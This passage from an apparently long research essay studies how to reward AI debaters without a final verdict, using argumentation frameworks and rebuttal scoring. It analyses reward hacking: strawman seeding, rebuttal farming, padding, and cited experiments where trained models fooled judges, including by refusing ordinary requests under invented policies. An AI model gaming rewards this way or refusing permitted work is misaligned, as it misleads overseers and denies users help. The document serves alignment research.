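| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, one of the reward-seeking methods, did best everywhere, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO everywhere, so the comparison depends heavily on which reward-seeking method we choose. The scores are also averages for individual answers, and FlowRL is designed to keep some lower-scoring ones. The experiment didn't test whether several of FlowRL's answers together covered more considerations than several of DAPO's.

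Zhang and colleagues also plotted 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions. The moral answers clustered more tightly than the mathematical ones. The researchers showed only six cases, though, and the embeddings they plotted may partly reflect differences in wording. In another example, a fashion blogger must choose between honesty and a brand's favour. Six answers from three training methods covered much the same considerations and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

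These answers were unlikely to vary much, because the same rubric scored them all. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* likewise attributes the pattern to current rubrics and doesn't conclude that diversity is unimportant. The experiment also tested variety between answers, so it is evidence at most against a reward for making each debate different from the last, not against credit by order within a debate or a separate reward for relevant points outside the reference set. Fu and colleagues' uniqueness reward also applied within a single response. None of these rewards would stop a debater from adding a new, relevant argument that is wrong.

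## What counts as a successful rebuttal when nobody wins?

Unlike a verdict, rewards for coverage and novelty give a debater no reason to expose a bad argument. A trainer who drops the verdict could reward each successful rebuttal instead. A judge would then have to decide whether each rebuttal succeeds.

### Four ways to answer an argument

Suppose a debater argues that younger patients usually have more years ahead, so giving them priority for ventilators would save more years of life. An opponent could reply in four ways.

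| Reply | Example | What remains of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a premise | The younger patients on this ward have advanced cancer and few years ahead | Nothing, unless its author can repair it |
| Break the inference | Younger people do live longer on average, but doctors know each patient's prognosis, and age adds little to that | A true premise that no longer supports the conclusion |
| Support the opposite conclusion | Patients have equal worth, so the hospital shouldn't rank them by age | All of it, with a new argument on the other side |
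| Outweigh it | The rule would save years of life, but treating patients as equals matters more | All of it, with less influence on the decision |

The philosopher John Pollock gave two of these replies their usual names, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red, for example, you have a reason to think it is red. Learning that the room has red lighting undercuts that reason but doesn't show that the wall is some other colour.

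Two arguments for opposite conclusions on a factual question can't both lead to the truth, so further evidence should eventually show which one was misleading. But both can be good arguments if the question is about values. In 1930 the philosopher David Ross described prima facie obligations, which give us a good reason to act but which other obligations can outweigh. Suppose a doctor promises to take her daughter to the cinema, then stays at the hospital for an emergency. She makes the right choice, but the promise still counts, and she probably owes her daughter an apology.

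Most disagreements about ventilators are like this. Prognosis challenges the reasoning behind years of life gained, but most of the other rows in our table are reasons for or against the age rule, and they can all be good reasons at once. A reason that is outweighed in one case can also decide another, where the heavier reason doesn't apply. If a trainer counted outweighing as a defeat, a debater could cite years of life, which has the largest weight, and claim to have defeated every other row. The claim that one consideration outweighs another still belongs on the map, where committee members with different weights can dispute it, but no debater should lose reward because of it.

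Some replies fall in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that further facts can weaken a reason, cancel it or reverse it. The fact that an act gives people pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but it becomes a reason not to if they take pleasure in others' suffering. On the ventilator question, one young patient's failing organs weaken the argument from years of life for that patient but not for another.

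### Which arguments survive?

Replies can have replies, so a judge needs a way to work out which arguments still stand at the end. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a method based on the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." It uses only a list of which arguments attack which and ignores what the arguments are about.

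In the most cautious version, we first accept every argument that has no attackers. We then reject any argument that an accepted one attacks. If we have rejected all of an argument's attackers, we accept it too, which is called reinstatement. We repeat these steps until nothing changes, and the accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Formally, a set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks each of that argument's attackers. We start with the empty set *E*₀ and let *E*ₖ₊₁ be all the arguments that *E*ₖ defends, until the set stops growing.

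Here is a small graph for the ventilator question.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A. Younger patients usually have more years ahead, so an age rule saves more years of life | – |
| B. Doctors can assess each patient's prognosis, and age adds little to that | A |
| C. In an emergency, doctors have no time to assess everyone's prognosis | B |
| D. This hospital already records a prognosis score for every patient on admission | C |

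Nothing attacks D, so we accept it and reject C. C was B's only attacker, so B is reinstated and we reject A. The accepted set grows from {D} to {B, D} and then stops.

If the debate had ended before D, we would have accepted C, rejected B and reinstated A. Each new argument in this chain reverses the status of every earlier one. The graph doesn't show whether a debate ended because nobody had a good reply or because the debaters ran out of turns, which greatly affects how much we should trust the result.

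Conflicts of value cause a different problem. In a well-known example that Dung discusses, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which suggests he wasn't. Each argument attacks the other, so neither is in the grounded extension. If we drew equal worth and a fair share of life as attacking each other, we would also accept neither, and the map would lose considerations worth 14 of the 40 points.

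Dung also defines a less cautious alternative, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defend every member. The Nixon example has two, one for each conclusion. Preferred extensions suit a divided committee better because they show two consistent positions. But it is simpler to reserve attacks for false premises and faulty inferences, and record opposing values as opposing reasons.

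### Giving arguments strengths

If each argument is either accepted or rejected, a rebuttal cannot partly weaken it. Graded versions of the framework give each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1, then lower it for attacking arguments and raise it for supporting ones. A strong attacker lowers it more than a weak one, and an attacker's strength also depends on the arguments against it.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give the formulas for two common versions. When an argument has one attacker and no supporters, they simplify to

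DF-QuAD: final strength = initial strength × (1 − *s*)

quadratic energy: final strength = initial strength / (1 + *s*²),

where *s* is the attacker's final strength. The next table applies them to our graph, starting with D and using invented initial strengths.

| Argument | Initial strength | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
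| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The formulas agree about B but disagree about whether A is still a fairly strong argument. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that existing formulas often give divergent or counterintuitive results, even for simple graphs without loops, and they propose another formula. A trainer who rewarded B's author for the damage to A would give a reward of 0.55 under DF-QuAD and 0.25 under quadratic energy.

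Using graphs to judge real debates has had mixed results. Han and colleagues tested several methods on six collections of debates and discussions with known outcomes, such as which side won or whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online discussion. Asking a model directly gave the right outcome 74.4% of the time. ArgLLM, an earlier method that has a model generate arguments and then combines them with a graded formula, was right 65.7% of the time.

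Han and colleagues' own method did better, with 78.4% accuracy. It generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the initial strength of the proposed answer from a separate model. That model alone was 77.0% accurate, so the graph added little. Extending the graph with arguments that support or attack the speakers' first arguments improved accuracy by only 0.09 points, which fits the finding that rebuttal rounds add almost nothing at test time. But the answer in all of these tasks was an outcome, so they don't test how well a graph identifies the individual arguments that should survive.

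### Three ways to score a rebuttal

A trainer could ask a judge for a yes or no on each attack, measure how much the attack changes a reader's confidence, or check what survives in the final graph. The table applies each rule to B's attack on A.

| Rule | What the judge has to supply | Reward for B's attack on A |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether B shows that A has a false premise or a broken inference | 1 if yes |
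| Change in confidence | A reader's confidence in A before and after reading B | 0.3 if it falls from 0.9 to 0.6 |
| Survival, accepted or not | Every attack between any two arguments | 1, or 0 if the debate stops after C |
| Survival, graded | Every attack and support, and every initial strength | 0.55 or 0.25, depending on the formula |

A yes-or-no verdict takes the least work to reach, since the judge only has to read two arguments and perhaps the author's reply. The trainer can also tell the judge to answer no when an attack merely outweighs its target. But a reply that seriously weakens an argument gets either the full reward or none.

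Measuring confidence gives partial credit, but only if the trainer asks about the right claim. If the question is whether the hospital should favour the young, the argument from equal worth will lower a reader's confidence without refuting anything about years of life. A better question is whether an age rule saves more years of life than a rule based on prognosis. The result also depends on the reader's starting point, since confidence that starts at 20% can fall by at most 20 percentage points, however good the rebuttal is. Readers can also change their minds for bad reasons, such as the rhetorical tactics that Liu and colleagues tested, and this measure would reward those changes too.

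Survival takes later replies into account, so B earns nothing if C is a good answer. But the judge has to get the whole graph right. Four arguments have 12 possible attacks, counting each direction separately, and 20 arguments have 380. If the judge overlooks just D's attack on C, our graph gives the wrong result for A, B and C.

For training, a yes-or-no verdict on each attack is probably the best place to start, since it is the easiest to check against human judgments. A trainer could withhold the reward until the author has had a chance to reply.

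### Can models judge arguments this well?

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models as judges of 631 debate speeches of about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The stronger models generally ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the much older GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

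Under GRPO, a judge that ranks responses correctly can be useful even if its scores are too low. A yes-or-no reward needs a cut-off, and if that were chosen from human ratings, a stricter model would reject rebuttals that people accept. The benchmark also doesn't test the hardest part of judging rebuttals, which is noticing that one step in an argument doesn't follow. Its raters judged whole speeches, in which good organisation and tone can make up for a weak argument.

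Judging how arguments affect each other seems harder. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank arguments from real and fictional debates without telling them which arguments attacked or supported which. They compared the models' rankings with those from a formula that scores arguments using all the attacks and supports. On 19 short debates, the average rank correlation was 0.11 with simple instructions and 0.46 when the prompt included three examples with step-by-step analysis. Correlations were lower on longer debates. In the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best average was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 for acts with 39 and 33 arguments.

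The four models were GPT-4o and three others of a similar age, so current models may do much better. The formula was also an odd standard for quality because it gave every argument the same initial strength, so a model could have lost points for ranking a silly argument low. Still, the results suggest that a trainer should ask a judge about one attack at a time and let a program work out the consequences for the rest of the graph.

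### Training a model to rebut

He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained a model called RebuttalAgent to answer criticism of scientific papers by peer reviewers. It first learned from about 70,000 synthetic examples, each of which analysed the reviewer's attitude and concerns, chose a strategy and then gave a response. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

*w*₁ × format + *w*₂ × reasoning + *w*₃ × response + *w*₄ × diversity.

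A program checked the format. The model itself, as it stood after the first stage, gave the other scores. It rated the response for persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence. The diversity score favoured responses that differed from a set of stock replies.

The training worked well by these standards. He and colleagues scored the responses from 0 to 10 with Rebuttal-RM, an evaluator they had trained separately. The original model averaged 7.96, the version trained only on examples averaged 8.27, and the final RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42. Experienced reviewers also preferred RebuttalAgent, giving it 9.57 on a sample of 100 comments and the original model 8.50.

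However, none of the reward's four parts measures whether the reviewer's criticism was sound. Responses had to use evidence from the paper, and He and colleagues left out criticisms that called for new experiments so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results. These are sensible precautions, but a model can still cite real evidence in a persuasive defence of a flawed method. A debater trained this way would probably learn to defend the argument from years of life equally well against good and bad objections, and the committee would find it harder to tell which objections were good.

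In the same experiments, He and colleagues also trained a variant directly on Rebuttal-RM's scores. Rebuttal-RM gave it 9.45, slightly more than it gave RebuttalAgent, but people gave it only 8.96, well below RebuttalAgent's 9.57. This looks like reward hacking, though 100 comments is a small sample. A variant trained on GPT-4.1's scores did not show the same drop, and people gave it 9.59.

### What rules can learn from checkable arguments

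Dung's method takes the list of attacks as given, as Heckett and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. They study a setting where the judge can check every argument directly. Their rules still choose a winner, but their work shows how much a judge can learn from a few arguments.

In one example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have more often come with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist's side and 8 support the other's, but the politician doesn't know which side has more and only has time to check four from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which is right.

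The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify than the economist with 8. More generally, the politician can publish a randomly ordered list of every set of four examples that either economist could submit, then choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 such sets and the other only 70, so the economist with fewer examples wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%. If each could submit only one example, that probability would be 20%. When the economists know each other's examples, a more elaborate rule reduces the chance of error to at most 0.0035%.

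These rules are more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a practical method. The random list for four examples would have about 129 million entries. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether there is a rule that never picks the wrong side is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

A trainer could apply the same basic idea to factual rebuttals by having the judge ask for evidence from a randomly chosen region or year. Suppose one debater says that older people avoid hospitals with age rules, and the other replies that they usually don't. A debater describing a common pattern could probably produce an example from the chosen region or year, while one who had found a single convenient hospital usually couldn't. But that example might not be the most informative one for the committee.

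The method fails for most of the ventilator table. It works only if the judge can verify the arguments and the side with more verifiable arguments is right. Nobody can verify how much weight equal worth should carry the way they can verify a productivity figure, and four minor considerations don't necessarily outweigh one major one.

### Who pays for a successful rebuttal?

The trainer can reward a successful rebuttal with a bonus or a transfer. A bonus adds to the rebutter's reward without reducing the reward of the defeated argument's author. A transfer moves reward from that author to the rebutter.

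The effect of this choice depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the first debater made arguments A and C in our graph, the second made B and D, and the judge found each attack convincing at the time. If each successful attack earned 1 point, the debaters would receive the following scores.

| Payment | Judge scores each attack when a debater makes it | Judge scores only the final graph |
|---|---|---|
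| Bonus | First debater 1, second debater 2 | First debater 0, second debater 2 |
| Transfer | First debater −1, second debater +1 | First debater −2, second debater +2 |

If the judge scores each attack immediately, the first debater keeps the reward for C even after D refutes it. Scoring the final graph removes that reward, but a debater may then have to wait until the end to learn whether an early attack earned one.

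A transfer leaves the debaters' combined reward unchanged, so this part of the game stays zero-sum even without a verdict. A bonus increases the combined reward with each successful rebuttal. Under a bonus, a debater loses nothing directly when the opponent refutes its careless argument, though making the argument gives the opponent a chance to earn reward. A transfer gives the debater a reason to check its arguments first, but also a reason to leave out true considerations that are hard to defend. For example, the claim that an age rule would damage trust in hospitals may be right, but a debater who can't prove it risks losing reward by making it.

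## How would debaters game these rewards?

If a trainer rewards debaters for new arguments and successful rebuttals, training will teach them the easiest ways to earn those rewards. One is strawman seeding, where a debater makes weak arguments so that they count as new or give the opponent something easy to refute. Another is rebuttal farming, where a debater collects rewards from many easy or trivial refutations. A debater can also pad its case with extra length, near-duplicates or trivial points to raise its coverage or novelty score. Training experiments have already produced padding and something close to rebuttal farming, but they don't appear to have produced strawman seeding, which is still a prediction.

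### Strawman seeding

Suppose a trainer gives 2 points for a new, relevant argument and 1 point for a successful rebuttal. The first debater says that young patients are lighter to lift, so an age rule would protect nurses' backs. The second replies that many 30-year-olds weigh more than many 80-year-olds. The first debater earns 2 points and the second earns 1, but the committee has learned nothing useful. If each debater offers five arguments like this and refutes the other's five, each earns 15 points. If each had made three sound arguments instead, each would have earned 6.

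If a weak argument earns its author *c* and refuting it earns the opponent *b*, every refuted strawman adds *c* + *b* to the debaters' combined reward. The debaters don't need to coordinate, because the author keeps *c* even if the argument is refuted, and the opponent gains *b* by refuting it. Since one model usually plays both roles, training would teach it to write strawmen and refute them.

A fixed reference set gives some protection against strawmen, which should match nothing on the list. But a careless matcher might count the argument about nurses' backs as "burden on staff". The debater would then get that row's 2 points, and the map would seem to cover a consideration that nobody had properly raised.

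The experiments so far gave debaters no reason to seed strawmen. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the rewards of the generator and the critic always added up to 1, so a generator that planted a weak step for the critic to find would have lost. When the judge was weak, their critic did learn the related trick of falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. A program can catch some misrepresentation by checking quotations against the transcript, but it wouldn't catch seeding, because a debater did make the weak argument.

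Seeding would be easier to see in statistics from many debates. If the number of arguments per debate and the share refuted by the first reply both rise during training, the debaters are probably seeding. A trainer could also ask the same model for its best arguments outside the debate and compare them with the ones it makes in the debate. Filtering arguments by quality may not help much. Carro and colleagues found that models wrote higher-rated arguments for positions they didn't hold, so a model could probably write a polished argument with a deliberate flaw for its opponent to rebut.

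The best remedy is to make the author pay for a defeat. The trainer cancels *c* if the opponent defeats the argument, and charges the author *t*. If the argument has a chance *p* of surviving, the author's expected reward is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*t*. A debater then gains by offering it only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*t*, or equivalently *p* > *t*/(*c* + *t*).

| Charge for a defeated argument | Survival chance above which an argument pays |
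|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A quarter of *c* | 20% |
| Equal to *c* | 50% |
| Three times *c* | 75% |

With *c* = *t* = 2, a strawman with a 5% chance of surviving loses its author 1.8 points on average, so the debater leaves it out. But the debater also leaves out every other argument that is more likely than not to lose. Suppose the hard-to-prove claim about trust in hospitals has a 40% chance of surviving, and both the reward and the charge equal its weight of 3. Making the claim loses the debater 0.6 points on average, so the claim will be missing from the map.

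The penalty is hardest on minority views, because an argument's survival depends on the judge as well as on its merits. Some of the hospital's patients might believe that the young should give way to their elders. If the judge's training data contained few serious defences of that view, an argument for it might have only a 30% chance of surviving, and the penalty would deter debaters from adding it to the map. A trainer can instruct the judge to reject an argument only if it has a false premise or a faulty inference, but the judge may still be more likely to rate a premise false when the view is unfamiliar.

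A smaller penalty for losing is a reasonable compromise. If the penalty is a quarter of *c*, the argument about elders earns 0.125*c* on average, while the strawman still loses about 0.19*c*. This works only if strawmen are much less likely to survive than contested arguments. The trainer should also keep *b* no higher than *t*, because otherwise each defeat adds *b* − *t* to the debaters' combined reward, and they could gain by taking turns losing. A small penalty for losing therefore means a small reward for refuting, which gives debaters less reason to look for bad arguments to refute.

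### Rebuttal farming

Suppose the first debater argues that younger patients usually have more years ahead. The second could use its turn to explain why prognosis is a better guide than age, which would have a 60% chance of persuading the judge. Or it could make four quibbles: "usually" is vague, some young people die in accidents, a few 80-year-olds live to 100, and nobody can be certain how long a patient will live. All four are true, and each has a 70% chance of counting as a successful rebuttal.

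The table shows the average reward for each choice under several rules. It assumes that the years-of-life argument has its usual weight of 10, that a successful quibble removes 1% of that weight, and that the objection from prognosis removes half.

| Rule | Four quibbles | Objection from prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per success | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 point per success, −1 per failure | 1.6 | 0.2 |
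| At most 1 point for each target | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Only one attempt at each target | 0.7 (for one quibble) | 0.6 |
| Each success pays the target's weight | 28 | 6 |
| Each success pays the weight it removes | 0.28 | 3 |

Penalizing failed attempts does little to discourage quibbling, because the quibbles are true. Capping the reward doesn't help much either, since at least one of four attempts nearly always succeeds. Limiting the number of attempts makes quibbling and raising the objection about prognosis almost equally rewarding. Scaling the reward to the strength of the target argument stops a debater from seeking out weak arguments, but the debater can still quibble with the strongest ones. Of these changes, only rewarding debaters for how much they weaken the target argument makes the objection about prognosis the better choice.

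The training result closest to farming comes from the concurrent debate experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, which based rewards on the judge's verdict instead of a count of rebuttals. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete. When the debate included a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly. The published results come from a single random seed, though Wells and colleagues say their other runs were consistent with them.

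Kenton and colleagues' critic also quibbled, and their scoring slightly rewarded it for doing so. Complaints about a problem's wording seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which earned part of the reward. A trainer could reward only majorities, but then a good objection that won three of the eight votes would earn nothing. A critic may need that partial reward while it is still learning to explain its objections.

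Part of the problem is that a critic in these games gets no reward for conceding. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a simple version of this problem in a model trained to label mathematics solutions as true or false. When the training data were unbalanced, the model soon labelled almost everything false. With balanced data, training was fairly stable. A trainer could similarly include arguments that experts had already checked and reward the critic for leaving the sound ones alone. The trainer could also use these arguments to help detect farming, by measuring how often the critic attacks a sound argument and the judge agrees. On the ventilator question, though, most arguments that experts could certify would be factual, such as those about survival rates.

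A reward for damaging an argument can also be gamed. Wells and colleagues' critic learned to call a solution correct in its first message and then attack it in its last, when the other side could no longer answer. If the reward were the fall in a reader's confidence, praising an argument first would increase the reward. The trainer should therefore measure the argument's strength before the critic speaks. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time and heavily penalising critiques that the other side can show to be spurious. They don't know whether such fixes would make the game robust or just uncover subtler failures.

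The main drawback of rewarding objections by how much they damage an argument is that the judge has to estimate the damage. Deciding whether an objection succeeds is much easier than deciding whether it removes 1% or 50% of the argument's weight. Debaters also have little reason to correct small errors. For example, a critic can earn at most 3 points for rebutting a false claim about trust in hospitals, however important the claim is to the older patients who read the map.

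A trainer could instead require debaters to attack the strongest version of an argument. Before the debater replies, another model might restate the years-of-life argument as "Among patients with the same chance of leaving hospital, the younger ones usually gain more years." None of the four quibbles would weaken this version much. The objection from prognosis, which was a good reply to the original argument, would also be less effective against it. The map should then show the improved argument and explain why it needed improving. This is probably the best rule for the reader, but it requires an extra model call for every target and lets a careless author benefit from another model's repair. The author shouldn't have to approve the restatement, because it could block every rebuttal by withholding approval.

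### Padding

Suppose a debater says that an age rule may break discrimination law. It then adds four sentences, saying that a patient could sue, that the hospital might have to pay damages, that lawyers are expensive, and that the hospital should keep good records. The lawsuit, damages and legal fees are parts of the same legal point, and the advice about records is trivial. If the trainer gives 1 point for each new sentence, the debater earns 5 points instead of 1.

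The next table compares some remedies, assuming that each sentence has six words and that a classifier puts all five in one group.

| Rule | First sentence only | All five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per sentence | 1 | 5 |
| Also charge 0.05 points per word | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Merge duplicates and pay once per group | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the credit for each further sentence in a group | 1 | 1.94 |
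| Halve the credit and charge for words | 0.7 | 0.44 |

A length penalty would have to be high to stop padding on its own. To cancel the gain from a six-word sentence, it would have to be a sixth of a point per word. At that rate, a 30-word explanation of discrimination law would lose 5 points, more than the 4 points the row is worth in our table, so debaters would mention the law without explaining it.

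Merging duplicates removes the gain from padding if the classifier is right, but if it wrongly merges equal worth and discrimination law, one of them earns nothing. Halving the credit for duplicates does less harm when the classifier is wrong, because the wrongly merged consideration still earns half. With a small length penalty added, the reward peaks at 0.9 points for two sentences, so the debater can develop the legal point a little but loses reward if it goes on. This combination seems the best remedy, though debaters will still underexplain points that need several sentences. A trainer could also give the opponent part of the credit for any duplicate it identifies, since a judge can check that claim by reading two sentences.

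Padding is the best documented of these behaviours. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, their model kept writing longer answers, and Kenton and colleagues' critic grew verbose without a word limit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a reward very close to coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that its answers met. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

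In the medical run with a strong training judge, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how the trained model's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed from the original's.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
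| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Answers also became longer during training and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this, because criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight and criteria for avoiding faults only 8.6%. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they trained each setup only once. But a pure coverage reward would be even more one-sided, because all of its weight would go to including things. The simplest check for padding, which they used, is to ask a judge without the list which of two maps is better.

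Debaters may also get credit for points they barely make. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in the medical run, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answer never made, or gave credit for being on the right topic. A debater facing such a judge could get credit for discussing discrimination law by writing only "there are legal issues here".

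*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping a rubric's criteria into dimensions and giving credit for a dimension only when all its criteria are met, instead of adding up the criteria. For our map, a debater might have to name the law, explain how an age rule could break it and say which side this supports. If the criteria were added up, naming the law alone would earn a third of the row's 4 points, but if all three are required, it earns nothing. A debater that gets two parts right also earns nothing, so early in training it may not get enough reward to learn the third.

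### Fooling the judge

All these remedies rely on the judge to recognise a defeat, estimate damage or spot a duplicate, so a debater may find it easier to trick the judge than to improve its arguments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports how well models can learn to do this on general requests with no single right answer. Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller models to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others scored immediately. Liu and colleagues then used the smaller judges to train other models.

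Models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither giving the judge a rubric for each request nor penalising the trained model for drifting from its original behaviour prevented it. The rubric results are discouraging for a coverage reward, because the rubrics failed even though gpt-oss-120b wrote them and they made the judge agree with it more often.

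With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a trained Llama 3.1 8B was refusing ordinary requests. It claimed that a policy forbade them, wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct and then made up the policy. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose this model's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

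Another model, trained with a judge that compared two answers, invented extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request. A debater could likewise claim that the committee only wants arguments with a legal basis. The judge might then discount an opponent's point about equal worth, even though the committee never set that requirement.

These models had no opponent to object. Arnesen and colleagues found some evidence that an opponent helps. The models they trained to persuade a judge alone became more repetitive and learned strategies that worked on that judge but not on other models, while the models they trained in debates used more evidence from the story. However, the critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to overwhelm its judge in a debate, so an opponent doesn't always prevent gaming. If debaters earn rewards for rebutting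 arguments, an opponent also has little reason to point out an invented instruction unless the trainer rewards that too.

The stronger judge that Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest could detect some of these tricks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a stronger judge, from a different model family, every 20 training steps. It tracks how much higher the training judge's scores are and how often the stronger judge rejects a criterion that the training judge accepted. But this check would have missed the fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which fooled the stronger judge too. People should therefore also read a random sample of debates, including some with excellent scores.

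Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second judge. They gave the trained model the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. If training is teaching the model to satisfy the rubric, the gap between the two probabilities should shrink. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A trainer could use this to decide when to stop. The check wouldn't detect padding that the rubric itself encourages, because answers written to satisfy the rubric contain the same padding.

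### Predicting the first trick

A trainer could also look for weaknesses before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) tested whether they could predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. Their judges sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a single opening brace, as the right answer to a mathematics problem. They calculated the "exposure" of each kind of nonsense by multiplying how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

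A small Qwen model almost never produced these patterns naturally, so Lyu and colleagues added some to its earlier training at different rates. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most often. The table applies the same calculation to our three behaviours, with invented rates and 256 responses per training step.

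| Behaviour | Share of responses | How often the judge rewards it | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 20% | 60% | 30.7 |
| Quibbling rebuttals | 10% | 50% | 12.8 |
| Strawman seeding | 0.5% | 80% | 1.0 |

On these numbers, padding would take over first. Seeding might never spread because the model rarely does it, even though the judge rewards it most reliably. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread, but that threshold comes from a small model solving mathematics problems and may be quite different in debate.

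All of this exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO reinforces a successful trick more strongly when few other responses in its group earn a reward. If only one response in a group of eight is rewarded, its normalised score is about 2.5. If six are rewarded, each scores about 0.5. With a novelty reward, honest debaters could seldom earn anything late in a debate, once the obvious considerations have been used up. An occasional strawman might then be the only response in its group to earn a reward.

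Exposure was less useful for predicting what happened after the first exploit. In several runs a different pattern later took over, always one that the judge accepted more often than the first. Strawmen could replace padding in the same way if the model still produced a few. The model also found a new pattern in four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked one by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of them. A trainer who fixes padding should run the audit again with the new reward before training continues.

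## Does the argument for honesty survive without a zero-sum game?

A trainer who fixes one trick at a time will always be responding to tricks the debaters have already found. The original argument for debate relied on a better defence, an opponent who gains by exposing the trick, but it assumed a zero-sum game.

A zero-sum game gives each debater a motive to expose the other's lies. It also makes collusion pointless, because the payoffs always add up to the same total, so no deal can leave both debaters better off. Each debater gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, so training can't settle into one where both do better by ignoring each other's lies.

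Without an overall verdict, a trainer can reward each debater for the considerations it adds and the claims it refutes, or give both the same score for the finished map. Either choice weakens all of these protections.

### When silence pays

Suppose the debaters have separate rewards, and on each turn a debater can either add a consideration or challenge a false one that its opponent added. Adding a consideration earns 1 point whether or not it is true. A challenge earns *s* points with probability *k* and nothing otherwise. That averages *ks* points, so a debater challenges only if *ks* is greater than 1. If *k* is 0.6, *s* has to be above 1.67.

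When *ks* is below 1, each debater does better by adding another consideration than by rebutting one, whatever the other does. False considerations then stay on the map even if both debaters know they are false, without any need for an agreement between them.

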